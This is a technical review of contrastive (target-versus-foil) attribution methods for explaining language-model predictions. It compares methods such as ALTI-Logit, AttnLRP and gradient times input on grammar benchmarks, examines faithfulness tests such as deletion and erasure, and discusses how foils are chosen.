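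The result for gradient times input conflicts with Yin and Neubig's. On the nine paradigms that both studies use, the contrastive version averages 0.61 in Yin and Neubig's results, but 0.48 for GPT-2 Small and 0.51 for GPT-2 XL in Ferrando and colleagues' results. Random scores average 0.51 in both studies, so the labels are probably much the same. The choice of model doesn't explain the gap either. Yin and Neubig say they used the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2, which is GPT-2 XL. But they may have run GPT-2 Small, because their values for gradient norm are within 0.01 of Ferrando and colleagues' values for that model on six of the nine paradigms, and never within 0.02 of those for GPT-2 XL. With either model, the two teams' averages for what should be the same score differ by at least 0.1, which is more than any average gain from adding a foil.

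### Natural sentences and newer models

Arras and colleagues built a larger test because BLiMP's sentences are short and artificial. They started with about 30,000 Wikipedia sentences in which one to four nouns of the opposite number stand between the subject and its verb, as "cabinet" does in "The keys to the cabinet are". A method could wrongly pick any of these nouns instead of the subject. They used a parser to find each verb's subject, then discarded sentences where the word found wasn't an ordinary subject or where the verb's singular or plural form took more than one token, leaving about 28,600 sentences each for GPT-2 and Llama 3.

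They explained the difference between the two verb forms' logits, higher minus lower, and scored only the sentences where the correct form had the higher logit (92% to 96% of all sentences, depending on the model). The table gives the MRR for the four models that generate text from left to right.

| Method, contrastive | GPT-2 Small | GPT-2 XL | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
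| ALTI-Logit | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.62 | 0.56 |
| LRP, constant attention weights | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.62 |
| AttnLRP | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Gradient norm | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| Gradient times input | 0.35 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Random scores | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

ALTI-Logit is clearly the best method on GPT-2, as AttnLRP is on Llama 3. Gradient times input is close to random throughout, which matches the findings of Ferrando and colleagues but not those of Yin and Neubig.

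The methods rank differently on the two families of models. AttnLRP differs from the older LRP mainly in tracing relevance through the attention weights, which lowers the MRR on GPT-2 Small from 0.71 to 0.63 but raises it on Llama-3.2-1B from 0.53 to 0.81. Arras and colleagues say they can't yet explain this, since the models consist of mostly similar parts. The best method in this table may therefore not be the best for another family, so anyone who wants to explain a different family would do better to run a test like this one on it first.

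ALTI-Logit's poor results on Llama 3 may be partly due to the marker that these models read before the first word of a text. In the examples that Arras and colleagues print, ALTI-Logit gave both this marker and the subject high scores. If the marker ranks first and the subject second, the reciprocal rank is only 0.5, even though a reader who knew to ignore the marker would still identify the subject. But AttnLRP also put the subject among the top two tokens more often than ALTI-Logit did, in 88% of sentences against 69% on Llama-3.2-1B, so ignoring the marker would probably narrow the gap but not close it.

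Arras and colleagues also tested two sizes of BERT, an older model that reads the text on both sides of a hidden word. Gradient norm did well on BERT, and on the smaller model it had the highest MRR, 0.72, just ahead of AttnLRP with 0.71. The inputs average 30 tokens, and random scores get an MRR of only 0.15, so 0.72 is a better result on BERT than it would be on GPT-2.

The methods with the best MRR usually rank the subject first, but they give most of the positive score to other words. The study also measured the subject's share of all positive scores, which for these methods was 34% on GPT-2 Small and 39% on Llama-3.2-1B. If the scores were shown as colours over the text, a reader would see several coloured words, with the subject somewhat darker.

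A stricter measure requires the subject to have a positive score and every other token a score of zero or less. On this measure, the decomposition methods did worse than random scores on every model. Arras and colleagues take this as a sign that the requirement is wrong. Their view is reasonable, because grammar does not require every other word to favour the wrong verb or have no effect. Still, the result is some reason to be cautious about reading every positive score as support for the target and every negative one as support for the foil.

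### A mistake in the labels

Ferrando and colleagues had already used natural sentences of this kind and reported an MRR of about 0.60 for ALTI-Logit on GPT-2 Small. Arras and colleagues got 0.81 and traced the difference to a mistake in the earlier study's labels, which marked the first subject in the sentence even when it wasn't the subject of the verb in question. In the invented sentence "The guard says that the keys to the cabinet are", the label would be "guard", so a method that correctly ranked "keys" first would lose points.

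The mix of sentences may also account for some of the difference. The figure of 0.60 is an equally weighted average of four sets, which seem to differ in the number of nouns between subject and verb. Pooling all the sentences could weight the sets differently. But errors in the answer key will lower a good method's score, and the correction changed ALTI-Logit's score by about 0.2, several times the average gain from a foil in Yin and Neubig's test.

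The mistake had less effect on the comparison between methods. Even with the faulty labels, ALTI-Logit had the highest MRR on all four sets for GPT-2 Small. This fits Arras and colleagues' view that the remaining errors don't noticeably affect how the methods compare. They acknowledge that the parser is sometimes wrong and that the sentences may contain misspellings and bad grammar. Yin and Neubig likewise describe their software's accuracy as fairly high but not perfect. So the order of methods in these studies is more reliable than any particular value, at least where the gaps are large.

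### What has been compared with what

All the methods in Arras and colleagues' table explain the difference between two logits, so the table shows which method finds the subject best when there is a foil, but not whether the foil helped. The same is true of Ferrando and colleagues' results. Of the three studies, only Yin and Neubig's compares explanations with and without a foil, and it does so for three methods that later did much worse than decomposition.

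The missing experiment would be easy to run. One could compute ALTI-Logit and AttnLRP scores for the logit of "are" alone, on the same 28,600 sentences, and compare them with the scores for "are" against "is". The foil might matter more for these methods than it did for the gradient methods, though this is untested. On GPT-2, AttnLRP scores for a single raw logit mostly explain a large constant, which the foil removes.

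Random scores are also a weak baseline. A method can beat them by favouring a position, as ordinary gradient times input did, or by favouring certain kinds of words. Three of the five rules from BLiMP mark a noun, a name or a verb, so a crude rule like "rank nouns and verbs first" might do quite well on those without using any information about the model. *NormXLogit* (Abbasi, Modarres and Pilehvar, 2024) presents a method close to such a rule. It multiplies the length of each token's input vector by the score that the model's output layer gives the prediction when applied to that token's final vector. The input vector's length tends to be greater for rarer and more informative words, and is the same whatever the model predicts. *NormXLogit* reports that the method agrees with the evidence in BLiMP better than existing approaches do. This may be because the method is good, or partly because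 the marked words tend to be informative. Comparing the methods with the input vector's length alone, or with a rule that picks the first noun in the sentence, would help to separate these explanations.

### Sentences with two cues

The test assumes that only the marked word shows which verb form is correct, but other words often show it too. In "Many people have", both "many" and "people" are plural, so a model could use either to choose "have" over "has", but the rule marks only "people". If the model uses "many" and a method correctly ranks it first, with "people" second, the reciprocal rank is 0.5 instead of 1. Ferrando and colleagues dropped two of the 11 BLiMP paradigms for this reason, because a large share of their sentences begin with a quantifier followed directly by the subject and the verb.

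The paradigms Yin and Neubig kept have the same problem in places. Their example for the number of a pronoun is "Many teenagers were helping themselves", with "herself" as the foil. The rule selects words that refer to the same people as "themselves", which gives "teenagers". But "were" is also plural, and it is closer to the pronoun. A model that had learned to match pronouns with verbs would get this sentence right without using "teenagers".

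Natural sentences contain such pairs too. "These keys to the cabinet are" has a plural determiner as well as a plural subject, and none of Arras and colleagues' filtering steps would remove it. A test could mark every word that carries the relevant number and accept any of them as correct, though that would make the test easier. It could instead keep only sentences with a single cue, such as "The keys to the cabinet", where "the" can go with a singular or a plural noun. A low rank for "keys" would then be harder to attribute to the labels.

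## Whether the scores show what the model used

An attribution method can rank the grammatical evidence first even when the model never used it. Suppose a model gives "have" a higher probability than "has" after "Many teenagers" only because it has learned that "many" goes with plural verbs. A method that tends to rank nouns highly would put "teenagers" first and score perfectly on a grammar test, even though the model didn't use that word. Researchers test what a model used by changing the input and seeing how the output changes, which is harder when two words carry the same information.

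### Evidence that two words share

Suppose now that the model can use either word. These invented numbers show how far it prefers "have" to "has":

| Words in the input | Logit difference |
|---|---|
| "Many" and "teenagers" | 2.0 |
| "teenagers" only | 1.9 |
| "Many" only | 1.9 |
| Neither | −1.0 |

Erasing either word alone gives it a score of 2.0 − 1.9 = 0.1, as if neither mattered much. Erasing both lowers the difference by 3.0 and makes "has" the more likely verb. Either word is nearly enough to produce the full difference, so erasing one has little effect while the other remains.

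If we erase "Many" first and then "teenagers", the drops are 0.1 and 2.9. In the opposite order, erasing "teenagers" gives a drop of 0.1 and erasing "Many" gives 2.9. The Shapley value, an idea from game theory, averages over all possible orders and gives each word 1.5. These scores do add up to 3.0, but removing either word alone gives a drop of only 0.1, so 1.5 overstates that effect by 1.4. An exact calculation requires evaluating every subset of the tokens, over a billion for 30 tokens, so programs estimate the value from a sample.

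A foil doesn't help here, because the numbers in the table are already logit differences and both words support the same verb.

### Removing words in order of score

The deletion test removes several words in turn, so it can pick up shared evidence that single erasures miss. It removes tokens one at a time, starting with the highest-scoring, and records the logit difference after each removal. If the scores are faithful, the difference should fall quickly. For "Many teenagers in Paris", removing the two plural words first lowers the difference from 2.0 to 1.9 and then to −1.0. If "Paris" has no effect on the verb, removing it second instead leaves the difference at 1.9. Many studies also remove the lowest-scoring tokens first, which should keep the difference high for as long as possible, and report the gap between the two curves.

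The test uses only the order of the scores. Scores of 0.1 for each plural word would get full marks, provided every other word scored lower.

A test of the scores also has to measure the quantity that the scores explain, as Nguyen (2026) argues in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*. For a contrastive explanation, that means keeping the same target and foil throughout and recording their logit difference. Nguyen explained the logit, the log-probability and the probability of the same predicted token, and the resulting rankings of the prompt tokens correlated with each other at only 0.47 to 0.62. A ranking made for one quantity may therefore look unfaithful when someone tests it on another.

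Some tests record only whether the prediction has changed. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) does this for classification tasks, removing 5% of the tokens at each step. Such a test would miss a drop in the logit difference from 2.0 to 0.1, since "have" would still score higher.

### Texts the model would never normally see

Like single erasure, the deletion test gives the model unfamiliar inputs, and this problem grows as the test removes more words. The logit difference may fall just because the model processes broken English poorly.

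Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, measured how often deleting or replacing high-scoring words makes a text unnatural, using contrastive scores and two versions of Gemma-2B. They counted a text as unnatural if the model assigned it a lower probability than 99% of the original sentences. With the instruction-tuned version and sentences from film reviews, deleting the top-scoring words made between 20% and 81% of the texts unnatural, depending on the attribution method. Replacing the words with a marker for an unknown or hidden token made at least 93% unnatural. With a version they fine-tuned to classify the reviews, almost none of the texts counted as unnatural. That is only mildly reassuring, because such fine-tuning can make a model worse at recognising odd text.

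They instead have a second language model, the editor, rewrite the top-scoring tokens so that the text fits the foil. The editor starts with the top 10% of tokens and gets another 10% each time the prediction fails to switch, up to 50%. With a more faithful method, the editor should need to rewrite fewer tokens. The table shows the average percentage rewritten for the film reviews with one of the three editors.

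| Method, contrastive | Fine-tuned Gemma | Instruction-tuned Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 33.5 | 41.4 |
| Erasure | 35.5 | 40.8 |
| Gradient times input | 40.5 | 42.9 |
| Integrated gradients | 45.7 | 44.7 |
| Random scores | 44.6 | 44.8 |

On the instruction-tuned model, the best method beat random scores by only four percentage points, and no method beat them consistently when the task was to sort news stories by topic. The editor may partly explain the small gaps, because it can probably turn a positive review negative by writing "terrible" in almost any blank.

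The result for integrated gradients is weak evidence about the method itself. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh rescaled the target's and foil's scores separately before subtracting them, so evidence that supports both tokens equally no longer cancels. They also averaged the gradients over only five steps.

In *ICE*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) kept the original model and varied how they removed words. They kept the top-scoring 20% of the tokens, removed the rest, and checked how often this preserved the prediction better than keeping 50 random sets of the same size. On an entailment task with a Llama 3.2 model, attention weights beat the random sets 86% of the time when the other words were deleted, but only 43% of the time when they were replaced with words from other texts. Gradient scores stayed at about 83% either way, so which method ranked higher depended on how the words were removed.

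With deletion, 18 of Basu and Chakraborty's 56 combinations of model, task and method on English text did worse than random sets, and 14 of those 18 used gradients. Sixteen of the 18 still beat the random sets between 40% and 50% of the time. Basu and Chakraborty also compared their test results with how well the scores matched words that people had marked as important. They detected no correlation in three models, although with about 400 examples per model they could have missed a weak one. This is some direct evidence that a plausible ranking need not be faithful.

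### How well LRP agrees with erasure

Erasing each token separately is also called leave-one-out. You et al. used it as the reference for judging AttnLRP and LRP with constant attention weights. They hid one token at a time from the attention blocks of BERT models that classify film reviews as positive or negative. The table gives the average correlation with leave-one-out and the gap between the two deletion curves. Higher is better for both.

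| Method | Correlation, single sentences | Deletion gap, single sentences | Correlation, full reviews | Deletion gap, full reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 3.14 |
| LRP, constant weights | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.12 | 0.00 | −0.72 |

On single sentences, constant weights agree much better with leave-one-out than AttnLRP does. You et al. attribute this to AttnLRP's rule for softmax, which relies on the effect of small changes and can miss the effect of removing a token. Skipping that rule only in the upper half of the model, from layer 7 on, raised the correlation to 0.55, so most of the problem seems to come from those layers.

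But the table also raises doubts about using leave-one-out as the reference. On full reviews, both versions of LRP did about twice as well as leave-one-out on the deletion test, even though leave-one-out measures the effect of deletion directly. Shared evidence would explain this, because a long review usually expresses its opinion many times, so removing any one word changes little, as with "Many teenagers". For these reviews, the deletion test also removed 16 tokens at a time, which puts scores based on single tokens at a disadvantage. The low correlations of about 0.25 may therefore be due to weaknesses in leave-one-out as much as in LRP.

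The study computed both the LRP scores and the effects of erasure for the predicted label's logit alone, rather than for a contrastive target. With two labels this may make little difference, because the logits often move in opposite directions and their difference then behaves much like either one. But a language model's logits can rise and fall together, and subtracting the foil's logit would remove that shared movement from both LRP and leave-one-out. Their agreement could then improve or get worse, and the published correlations are not enough to tell which.

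The ranking also differs from the grammar results. On the smaller BERT model, Arras and colleagues found that AttnLRP ranked the subject higher than LRP with constant weights did, with an MRR of 0.71 against 0.64. The tasks are different, so both findings can be right, but they support opposite choices of method.

### Contributions in right and wrong predictions

Ferrando and colleagues changed no inputs in their grammar tests, but found that the known evidence contributed less when GPT-2 XL preferred the wrong form. A method that ignored the model's reasoning and divided the logit difference equally among all the words would produce the same pattern. With five words, the subject would get 0.4 if the acceptable verb led by 2, and −0.2 if it trailed by 1. The subject's score would be lower whenever the model erred, but so would every other word's. A more informative test would be whether the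 subject's contribution fell by more than those of the other words.

Even that would be a correlation. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) argues that most attribution methods measure associations relative to some reference, and that reading these associations as the effects of an intervention requires assumptions people rarely state. A correlation can suggest which sentences to investigate, and Ferrando and colleagues recommend ALTI-Logit as a debugging tool alongside other methods.

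Changing the subject from singular to plural is an easy intervention that keeps the text natural. If the model uses the subject, changing "A sketch of lights" to "Some sketches of lights" should shift its preference from "doesn't" to "don't". One could then check whether ALTI-Logit gives "sketch" a high score in the sentences where the preference shifts most. "A" and "Some" also signal number, so "The sketch" and "The sketches" would be a better pair because only the noun changes.

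### Whether one number per word is enough

The trouble with "Many teenagers" is an instance of a more general result. In an additive model, every word adds a fixed amount to the output, whatever the other words are:

$$\ell_t - \ell_f = b + \sum_i s(x_i)$$

No choice of scores fits all four rows of the table. The first three rows require a score of 0.1 for each word, which would leave a logit difference of 1.8 without those words, but the difference in the last row is −1.0.

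Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues (2025) prove in *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models* that transformers can't represent additive models, apart from trivial cases. The proof considers a text that repeats one word, such as "perfect perfect perfect". An attention head averages the value vectors, which are all identical here, so its output and everything the model computes from it are the same for one "perfect" as for ten. An additive model would add the word's score again for each repetition.

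The proof leaves out positional encodings, which could in principle let a transformer count the repetitions. Leemann and colleagues argue that a network of realistic size couldn't use the encodings to undo the averaging for every possible text. They also trained ordinary BERT and GPT-2 models, with positional encodings, on artificial texts in which each word added a fixed amount to the log-odds of a label. When they repeated "perfect", the models' output hardly changed.

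The theorem applies to contrastive targets too, because its output is already the difference between two logits. But it concerns scores that must work for every text. A contrastive explanation covers only one text, and its scores can add up to that text's logit difference. They can't in general predict the difference after someone removes a few words.

Scores can also give good rankings when their total is wrong. Nguyen applied integrated gradients to OLMoE, a model that sends each token through a few of its many subnetworks. The choice of subnetworks changed along the path from the baseline to the real input, and even with 200 steps the scores missed the correct total by a median of 47%. Yet the rankings beat random ones on the deletion test for 91% of the predicted tokens.

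Leemann and colleagues propose giving each word two numbers, a value $v_i$ and a positive weight $a_i$, and taking a weighted average:

$$\ell_t - \ell_f = \frac{\sum_i a_i v_i}{\sum_i a_i}$$

This model, called SLALOM, can reproduce the example by giving the rest of the sentence a value of −1 and a total weight of 1, and each plural word a value of about 2.11 and a weight of 14. The weighted average is 2.0 with both words, 1.9 with one and −1.0 with neither. The values show that both words favour "have", and the large weights show that either can outweigh the rest of the sentence.

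In tests on reviews, Leemann and colleagues removed up to ten random tokens and used each method's scores to predict the change in log-odds. SLALOM's squared error was up to 70% lower than that of the next best method, LRP. SLALOM might work less well for grammar, because it gives a word the same value and weight wherever it appears. A single SLALOM for all sentences would therefore treat "The keys to the cabinet" and "The cabinet to the keys" as the same input.

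### Which tokens can receive credit

All these tests assume that we know which tokens the explanation should cover. Nguyen argues that, for a model that writes whole sentences, we should first state which tokens these are, along with the quantity explained, the output, the process that generates it and anything held fixed. Suppose a model translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". By the time it writes "noir", its input contains the English sentence and its own words "Le chien est". An explanation of the next token can cover all of these words, but an explanation of how the prompt led to "noir" should cover only the English ones.

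Scores can look quite different depending on whether they cover all the earlier text or only the prompt. Nguyen had OLMoE answer 120 factual questions and explained the logit of each token it wrote. On average, the model's own earlier words received 29% of the total size of the scores, and the question received 25%. Most of the rest went to the markers that structure a chat, especially the one at the beginning. Someone who used these scores to judge the prompt's influence might conclude that the question hardly mattered. When Nguyen held the generated words fixed and scored only the prompt, about half of the five highest-ranked prompt tokens changed.

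A foil only specifies which quantity to explain, and Nguyen describes Yin and Neubig's contribution this way. But a foil may still reduce the confusion. If the foil is "blanc" (white), most of the score for "est" should cancel, because "est" supports both adjectives about equally, and "black" should then have the highest score. Nguyen didn't test contrastive scores, so it is unknown how much credit would move back to the prompt in practice.

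When the foil is the feminine form "noire", the deciding word is "chien", a masculine noun that the model wrote itself. An explanation limited to the prompt would have to leave out "chien" or attribute its influence to the English "dog", which has no grammatical gender. The deletion test should remove only words that the explanation covers. To test an explanation of the next token, we can delete "chien", but to test an explanation of the prompt's influence, we have to keep the French words and delete only English ones.

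## How the choice of foil changes the explanation

In the invented example "The keys to the cabinet", erasure gave "keys" a score of 3.5 for "are" against "is". Suppose erasing "keys" lowers the logits of "are" and "were" by 3 each. The score of "keys" for "are" against "were" is then 0. Both scores are correct, because a plural subject favours "are" over "is" but doesn't help choose between "are" and "were".

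For a target $t$ and two foils $f$ and $g$, the scores of an input token differ by

$$S^*_{t,f}(x_i) - S^*_{t,g}(x_i) = S^*_{g,f}(x_i)$$

because the target's own score occurs in both terms on the left and cancels. In the example, 3.5 − 0 is the score of "keys" for "were" against "is". The equation holds for erasure, gradient times input and the decomposition methods, though not for gradient norm. Replacing one foil with another therefore makes little difference if the input has little bearing on the choice between those two foils.

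### Four sources of foils

Grammar tests take the foil from a minimal pair, so the explanation shows which words affected the model's choice on a point of grammar. This works best when the target and foil differ only on that point, but some pairs differ in other ways too. "Themselves" and "herself" differ in gender as well as number. After "Amanda was respected by some", the target "waitresses" and the foil "picture" differ in number as well as in whether they name people. The word "some" is evidence for "waitresses", since "some picture" is odd English, but Yin and Neubig's rule counts only "respected" as evidence.

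The model's second choice is easier to find because a program can look it up for any prediction. Using it as the foil shows what put the model's word ahead of its closest rival. In the example, that rival is "were", so the explanation is about tense, and a reader who sees a score of 0 for "keys" might conclude that the model ignored the subject. The second choice can also be a near-synonym, or the same word with a capital letter, which leaves little to explain. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) call foils chosen this way "model-centric" and object that people may have a different alternative in mind.

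When the model has made a mistake, the obvious foil is the word it should have written. The explanation then shows what favoured the wrong word. To find such pairs, Tan and colleagues looked for the earliest token that makes the output go wrong. Four language models each proposed one, and people checked the proposals on which at least two models agreed. On three benchmarks, two or more models picked exactly the same token in 56% to 74% of failures, and tokens within three positions of each other in 87% to 89%. Being off by even one position matters, because the foil has to be an alternative at the point where the model went wrong.

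For the foil, they looked through the model's ten most likely tokens at that position and took the highest-ranked one that led to a correct answer. If there was none, they tried a larger model from the same family, and if that also failed, they chose a foil by hand. On GAIA2, they excluded 68% of all failures because no foil met their conditions, so the mistakes they explained may not be typical.

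The fourth source is the user, who may have expected a particular word. This foil fits the user's question best, but the model may have given the word a probability near zero, which can be checked first. If the user expected a noun where the model wrote a verb, the scores will mostly reflect grammar again. A program can also run the model a second time without part of the context and use the token it produces as the foil, as *Model Internals-based Answer Attribution for Trustworthy Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2024) does.

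Tan and colleagues tested how much the choice of foil matters by trying three more foils for each of 12 failures. On average, 7.5 of the ten tokens that most favoured the wrong word stayed the same. Two random sets of ten tokens would share only about two in a 54-token prompt, the average length on one of their benchmarks. But we should expect a good deal of overlap, because every explanation includes the target's own score and the new foils were all plausible alternatives at the same position. The result suggests that the choice between similar foils matters fairly little, but it doesn't cover a change such as the one from "is" to "were".

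### When nobody states the foil

People who ask why a model wrote a word usually don't name an alternative. Besch and Gerstenberg studied how people guess the foil when a why-question leaves it out. About 200 participants read 15 short scenarios. In one, Sally opens a window and someone asks why. A quarter of the participants chose whether the questioner meant why Sally rather than Frank opened it, why she opened it rather than leaving it shut, or why she opened it rather than turning on the air conditioning.

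The other participants never saw the question. One group judged which of these alternatives could happen next, before learning what Sally did. Another judged which was closest to what happened, and a third judged which could have happened instead. The share of people who chose a foil correlated at 0.82 with the share who thought it could have happened instead, compared with 0.62 for closeness and 0.58 for what could happen next.

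People therefore seem to revise their expectations once they know the outcome. In one version of the scenario, Frank wants cooler air, and the air conditioning would work better than the window. A reader might at first expect Frank to act. After learning that Sally opened the window, the reader is more likely to wonder why she didn't use the air conditioning. The wording may have raised the highest correlation somewhat, because the question about what could have happened and the list of possible foils both used "instead".

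In this experiment, what people expected before the outcome was the weakest guide to the foil, and a model's second choice is more like that kind of expectation. The comparison is loose, because the second choice comes from a model rather than a person and the scenarios were about actions. Still, a program that needs the user's foil would probably do better to show the predicted word first and then ask what the user thought could have been there instead.

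Besch and Gerstenberg also gave the task to four language models, the newest from 2025. Llama-3.1-70B's most common answer matched people's in 12 of the 15 scenarios, and GPT-5.2's matched in 10. Two smaller models matched in 5 and 6, about as many as expected from guessing among three options. The study suggests that people may need to state the foil when they ask a chatbot a why-question, even when there are only three possible foils.

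There is some evidence that a foil helps the reader when it is a good guess at what they would have chosen. Buçinca and colleagues had 628 people choose exercises for fictional characters, most with advice from an AI system. Some explanations compared the recommended exercise with the one people would probably pick, others with a random one or with the participant's own earlier answer. The table shows how participants did on later tasks without help, adjusted for their earlier performance.

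| Explanation during practice | Correct answers afterwards |
|---|---|
| Predicted foil | 47% |
| Participant's own answer as foil | 43% |
| Random foil | 41% |
| No foil | 39% |
| No AI advice | 32% |

The predicted foil clearly did better than no foil, but its lead over the random foil could be due to chance (p = 0.09). Surprisingly, participants' own answers didn't make the best foils. However, these participants saw the advice only after answering, so the timing differed as well as the foil. The explanations were also sentences about exercise, and people might not learn anything similar from scores over the words of a prompt.

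*Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) presents a method for explaining programs that act on explicit beliefs, desires and intentions. If a question names no foil, the method combines the explanations for all valid foils instead of guessing one. The valid foils are the other actions the program could have started with at the same decision point. This works when there are only a few options, such as getting coffee with one's own staff card or a colleague's. For a language model with 50,000 tokens to choose from, nearly every word in the prompt would matter against some foil, so the combined explanation would highlight most of the text.

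### Grouping foils by their explanations

Yin and Neubig used a very large number of foils to study the model itself. They expected GPT-2 to need similar evidence to rule out linguistically similar words, so that foils with similar explanations would form recognisable groups. For a target such as "he", the procedure has five steps:

1. Draw 500 random sentences from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. In the examples they print, the text stops where the target should come next.
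2. In each sentence, explain the target against each of the 10,000 most frequent tokens in the vocabulary. This gives 5 million explanations.
3. For each foil, join its 500 lists of scores into one long vector. If the texts average 20 tokens, the vector has 10,000 numbers.
4. Sort the 10,000 vectors into groups with k-means. This algorithm starts with a chosen number of centres, assigns each vector to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its vectors, and repeats until the groups settle.
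5. Average the vectors in each group and look for the input words with the highest scores.

They did this for ten frequent words from each of eight parts of speech, using gradient norm and gradient times input. This required 800 million explanations.

Many of the groups make linguistic sense. The table shows four of them, with some of the words whose embeddings are closest to the embedding of the group's first foil. ("Doesn" is the first part of "doesn't".)

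| Target | Foils in one group | Nearest neighbours of the first foil |
|---|---|---|
| he | she, her, herself, hers | her, he, they, we, it |
| man | fruit, mouse, ship, acid, glass | fruits, meat, flower, tomato |
| page | tabs, pages, icons, stops, boxes | tab, apps, files, browser |
| go | doesn, causes, looks, needs, makes | isn, didn, don, makes, gets |

The groups contain female pronouns, inanimate nouns, plural nouns and singular verbs. The inanimate group, which is for "man", also includes "fish", so "non-human" might describe it better. For "black", one group contains mostly colours and another contains words such as "Asian", "Chinese" and "English", which matches two senses of "black".

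The comparison with nearest neighbours shows that the groups are more than the words closest to their first member. The neighbours of "she" include "he" and "they", the neighbours of "tabs" include the singular "tab", and the neighbours of "fruit" are mostly other foods. This matters because similar words have similar embeddings, and groups that only reproduced these similarities would not show anything about how the model uses context.

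The embeddings may still contain the same groups. Each group forms around an average of many words, whereas the neighbours surround a single word. Yin and Neubig also print the 20 most frequent members of each group but the 20 closest neighbours. Running k-means on the embeddings of the same 10,000 tokens would have been a fairer comparison.

### Which words decided

The averages in the last step suggest that GPT-2 relied on men's names such as "James" and words such as "his" to choose "he" over female pronouns and names. When it wrote a pronoun of the wrong gender, names and pronouns of that gender in the text had often influenced it.

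When the model predicts "he" and the foil is a man's name, an earlier occurrence of that name favours "he" over the name. The earlier occurrence may also make the name more likely, but it raises the probability of "he" more. This fits ordinary English, in which writers usually switch to a pronoun after naming someone.

For nouns, the words that decide the choice change with the type of foil. "Sheet" and "clicking" favoured "page" over other singular nouns, while the determiner "a" favoured it over plural ones. The foil "tabs" differs from "page" in both number and meaning. Comparing "page" with "pages", and then "pages" with "tabs", separates the two differences. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) treats number as linear if all pairs of words that differ only in number differ in the same direction. If this holds, the part of the explanation due to number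 is similar for every plural foil, while the part due to meaning varies. Averaging the explanations over a large group of plural foils should then make the evidence for number, such as "a", stand out.

The main text of Yin and Neubig mentions groups of pronouns that differ from the target in gender or number, but the appendix reports no group for number. It suggests that the choice of pronoun often follows from choosing a gender, or from choosing between a pronoun and a name.

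Adjectives gave the oddest results. "Relativity" and "venom" were among the words that favoured "black" over other colours. Yin and Neubig describe the deciding words for adjectives as close in meaning to the target, but relativity has nothing to do with colour. The sentence containing it begins "Although general relativity can be used to perform" and describes a calculation, so "black" is presumably the start of "black hole". If so, "relativity" favours "black" because it makes "hole" likely to follow. Someone who expected a colour-related word would wrongly dismiss this explanation as noise.

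These findings depend on two gradient methods, one of which did little better than chance in later grammar tests on GPT-2. Averaging over many foils doesn't correct a bias that affects all of them, such as a preference for the last token. The more surprising results are therefore hypotheses to test by changing the input text.

### Whether similar scores mean a shared distinction

The step from "these foils have similar scores" to "GPT-2 makes this linguistic distinction" is weaker than it looks. For gradient times input on logits, a short calculation shows why. Suppose we scale up the vector of input token $i$ slightly, and let $u_i$ be the rate at which the model's final vector $h$ changes. The token's score for any output word $v$ is then $u_i \cdot w_v$, so its contrastive score is

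$$S^*_{GI}(x_i) = u_i \cdot w_t - u_i \cdot w_f$$

The first term is the same for all 10,000 foils, so it shifts all their vectors by the same amount. This shift doesn't change the groups that k-means finds.

The target therefore plays no part in the grouping. Unless the program rescaled each explanation first, the targets "he" and "page" would give the same groups on the same 500 sentences, apart from differences due to the random starting centres. Groups can differ between targets because Yin and Neubig drew new sentences for each one. The group of female pronouns shows that the words in those sentences affect the logits of "she", "her" and "herself" in similar ways, but it doesn't specifically explain why the model chose "he".

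The groups for the adverb "back" and the number "five" share 17 of their 20 listed foils, mostly very common words such as "the", "to" and "and". Yin and Neubig use groups like these to study how GPT-2 tells numbers from other words, but common words would form much the same group even if the target were not a number. The lists show only the most frequent members, so any two large, mixed groups would also look alike.

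The second term of the formula depends on the foil only through its output vector $w_f$, and GPT-2 uses the same vectors for its input embeddings. Two foils with nearly equal embeddings will therefore have nearly equal scores in every sentence. The explanations still add information beyond the embeddings, because a difference between two foils' vectors affects the scores only if words in the text move $h$ in that direction. This could be why "tabs" is grouped with "icons" and not with "tab", if the sentences contain more evidence about grammatical number than about the difference between tabs and icons.

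Gradient norm doesn't lose the target in this way, but because it has no sign, two foils may be grouped together even when the evidence points in opposite directions.

Yin and Neubig don't say which method produced which group. They also don't say how many groups there were or give a measure of how well the groups match grammatical categories, so it's hard to tell how typical the printed examples are. K-means always returns groups, even when the data contain none. Tan and colleagues used it to sort 23 model failures by how the scores built up from layer to layer. The resulting three groups agreed no better than chance with groups based on where the scores came from.

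Other studies have tested their groups by intervening in the model. Fekete and Bjerva (2024), in *Linguistically Grounded Analysis of Language Models using Shapley Head Values*, scored how much each attention head in BERT helped with each of the 67 BLiMP paradigms, then used k-means to sort the paradigms into ten groups. They switched off the ten heads that mattered most for one paradigm and measured the loss of accuracy on the others. If the paradigms in a group rely on the same heads, accuracy should fall more inside the group than outside it.

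Three of the six groups tested this way passed, compared with two of 125 random groups. The quantifier group failed, although quantifiers seem to be an obvious linguistic category. Its paradigms may rely on different heads, or on so many that losing ten doesn't matter. Another BERT group contained 25 paradigms from nine areas of grammar, and no single distinction seems to explain the grouping.

Examples of the same task can also depend on different parts of a model. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) looked for circuits, small sets of connections that reproduce a model's behaviour on a task. In one task, the model reads which object is in which box and then must name the object in a given box. A circuit found on questions about the first object reproduced 93% of Qwen2.5-7B's logit difference on such questions, but only 27%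 on questions about the eighth. Of 136 pairs of variants of the same task, only 43 had circuits that each worked on the other variant. Rai and colleagues therefore treat groups of similar attribution scores as hypotheses and test whether a circuit found for one group also works on the others.

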